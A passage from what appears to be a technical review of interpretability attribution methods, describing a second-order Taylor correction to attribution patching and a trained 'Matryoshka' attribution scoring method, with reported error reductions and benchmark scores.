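Another option is to correct the single gradient. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that most of its error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and hardly depends on the curvature of the patched component itself. They add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion,

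½ δᵀHδ,

where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of the output's second derivatives. Computing this term doesn't require the whole matrix, and the corrected estimate costs about three times as much as a backward pass. For large changes, they divide the patch into several steps and correct each one. On Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. IG would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task on models of this size. The correction depends on smooth activations: inside a region of a ReLU network, all second derivatives are zero, so it would change nothing.

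In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) instead train the scores directly. Their method repeatedly picks a random number of components to keep, replaces the activations of the others with values from a different prompt, and adjusts the scores so that the kept components preserve the original output. They prove that after one step of simple gradient descent, the expected scores match a centred form of IG, with some parts of the path weighted more than others. Further training moves the scores away from IG and towards whatever best preserves the output. The fully trained version scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for finding circuits, against 1.95 for the next best entry.
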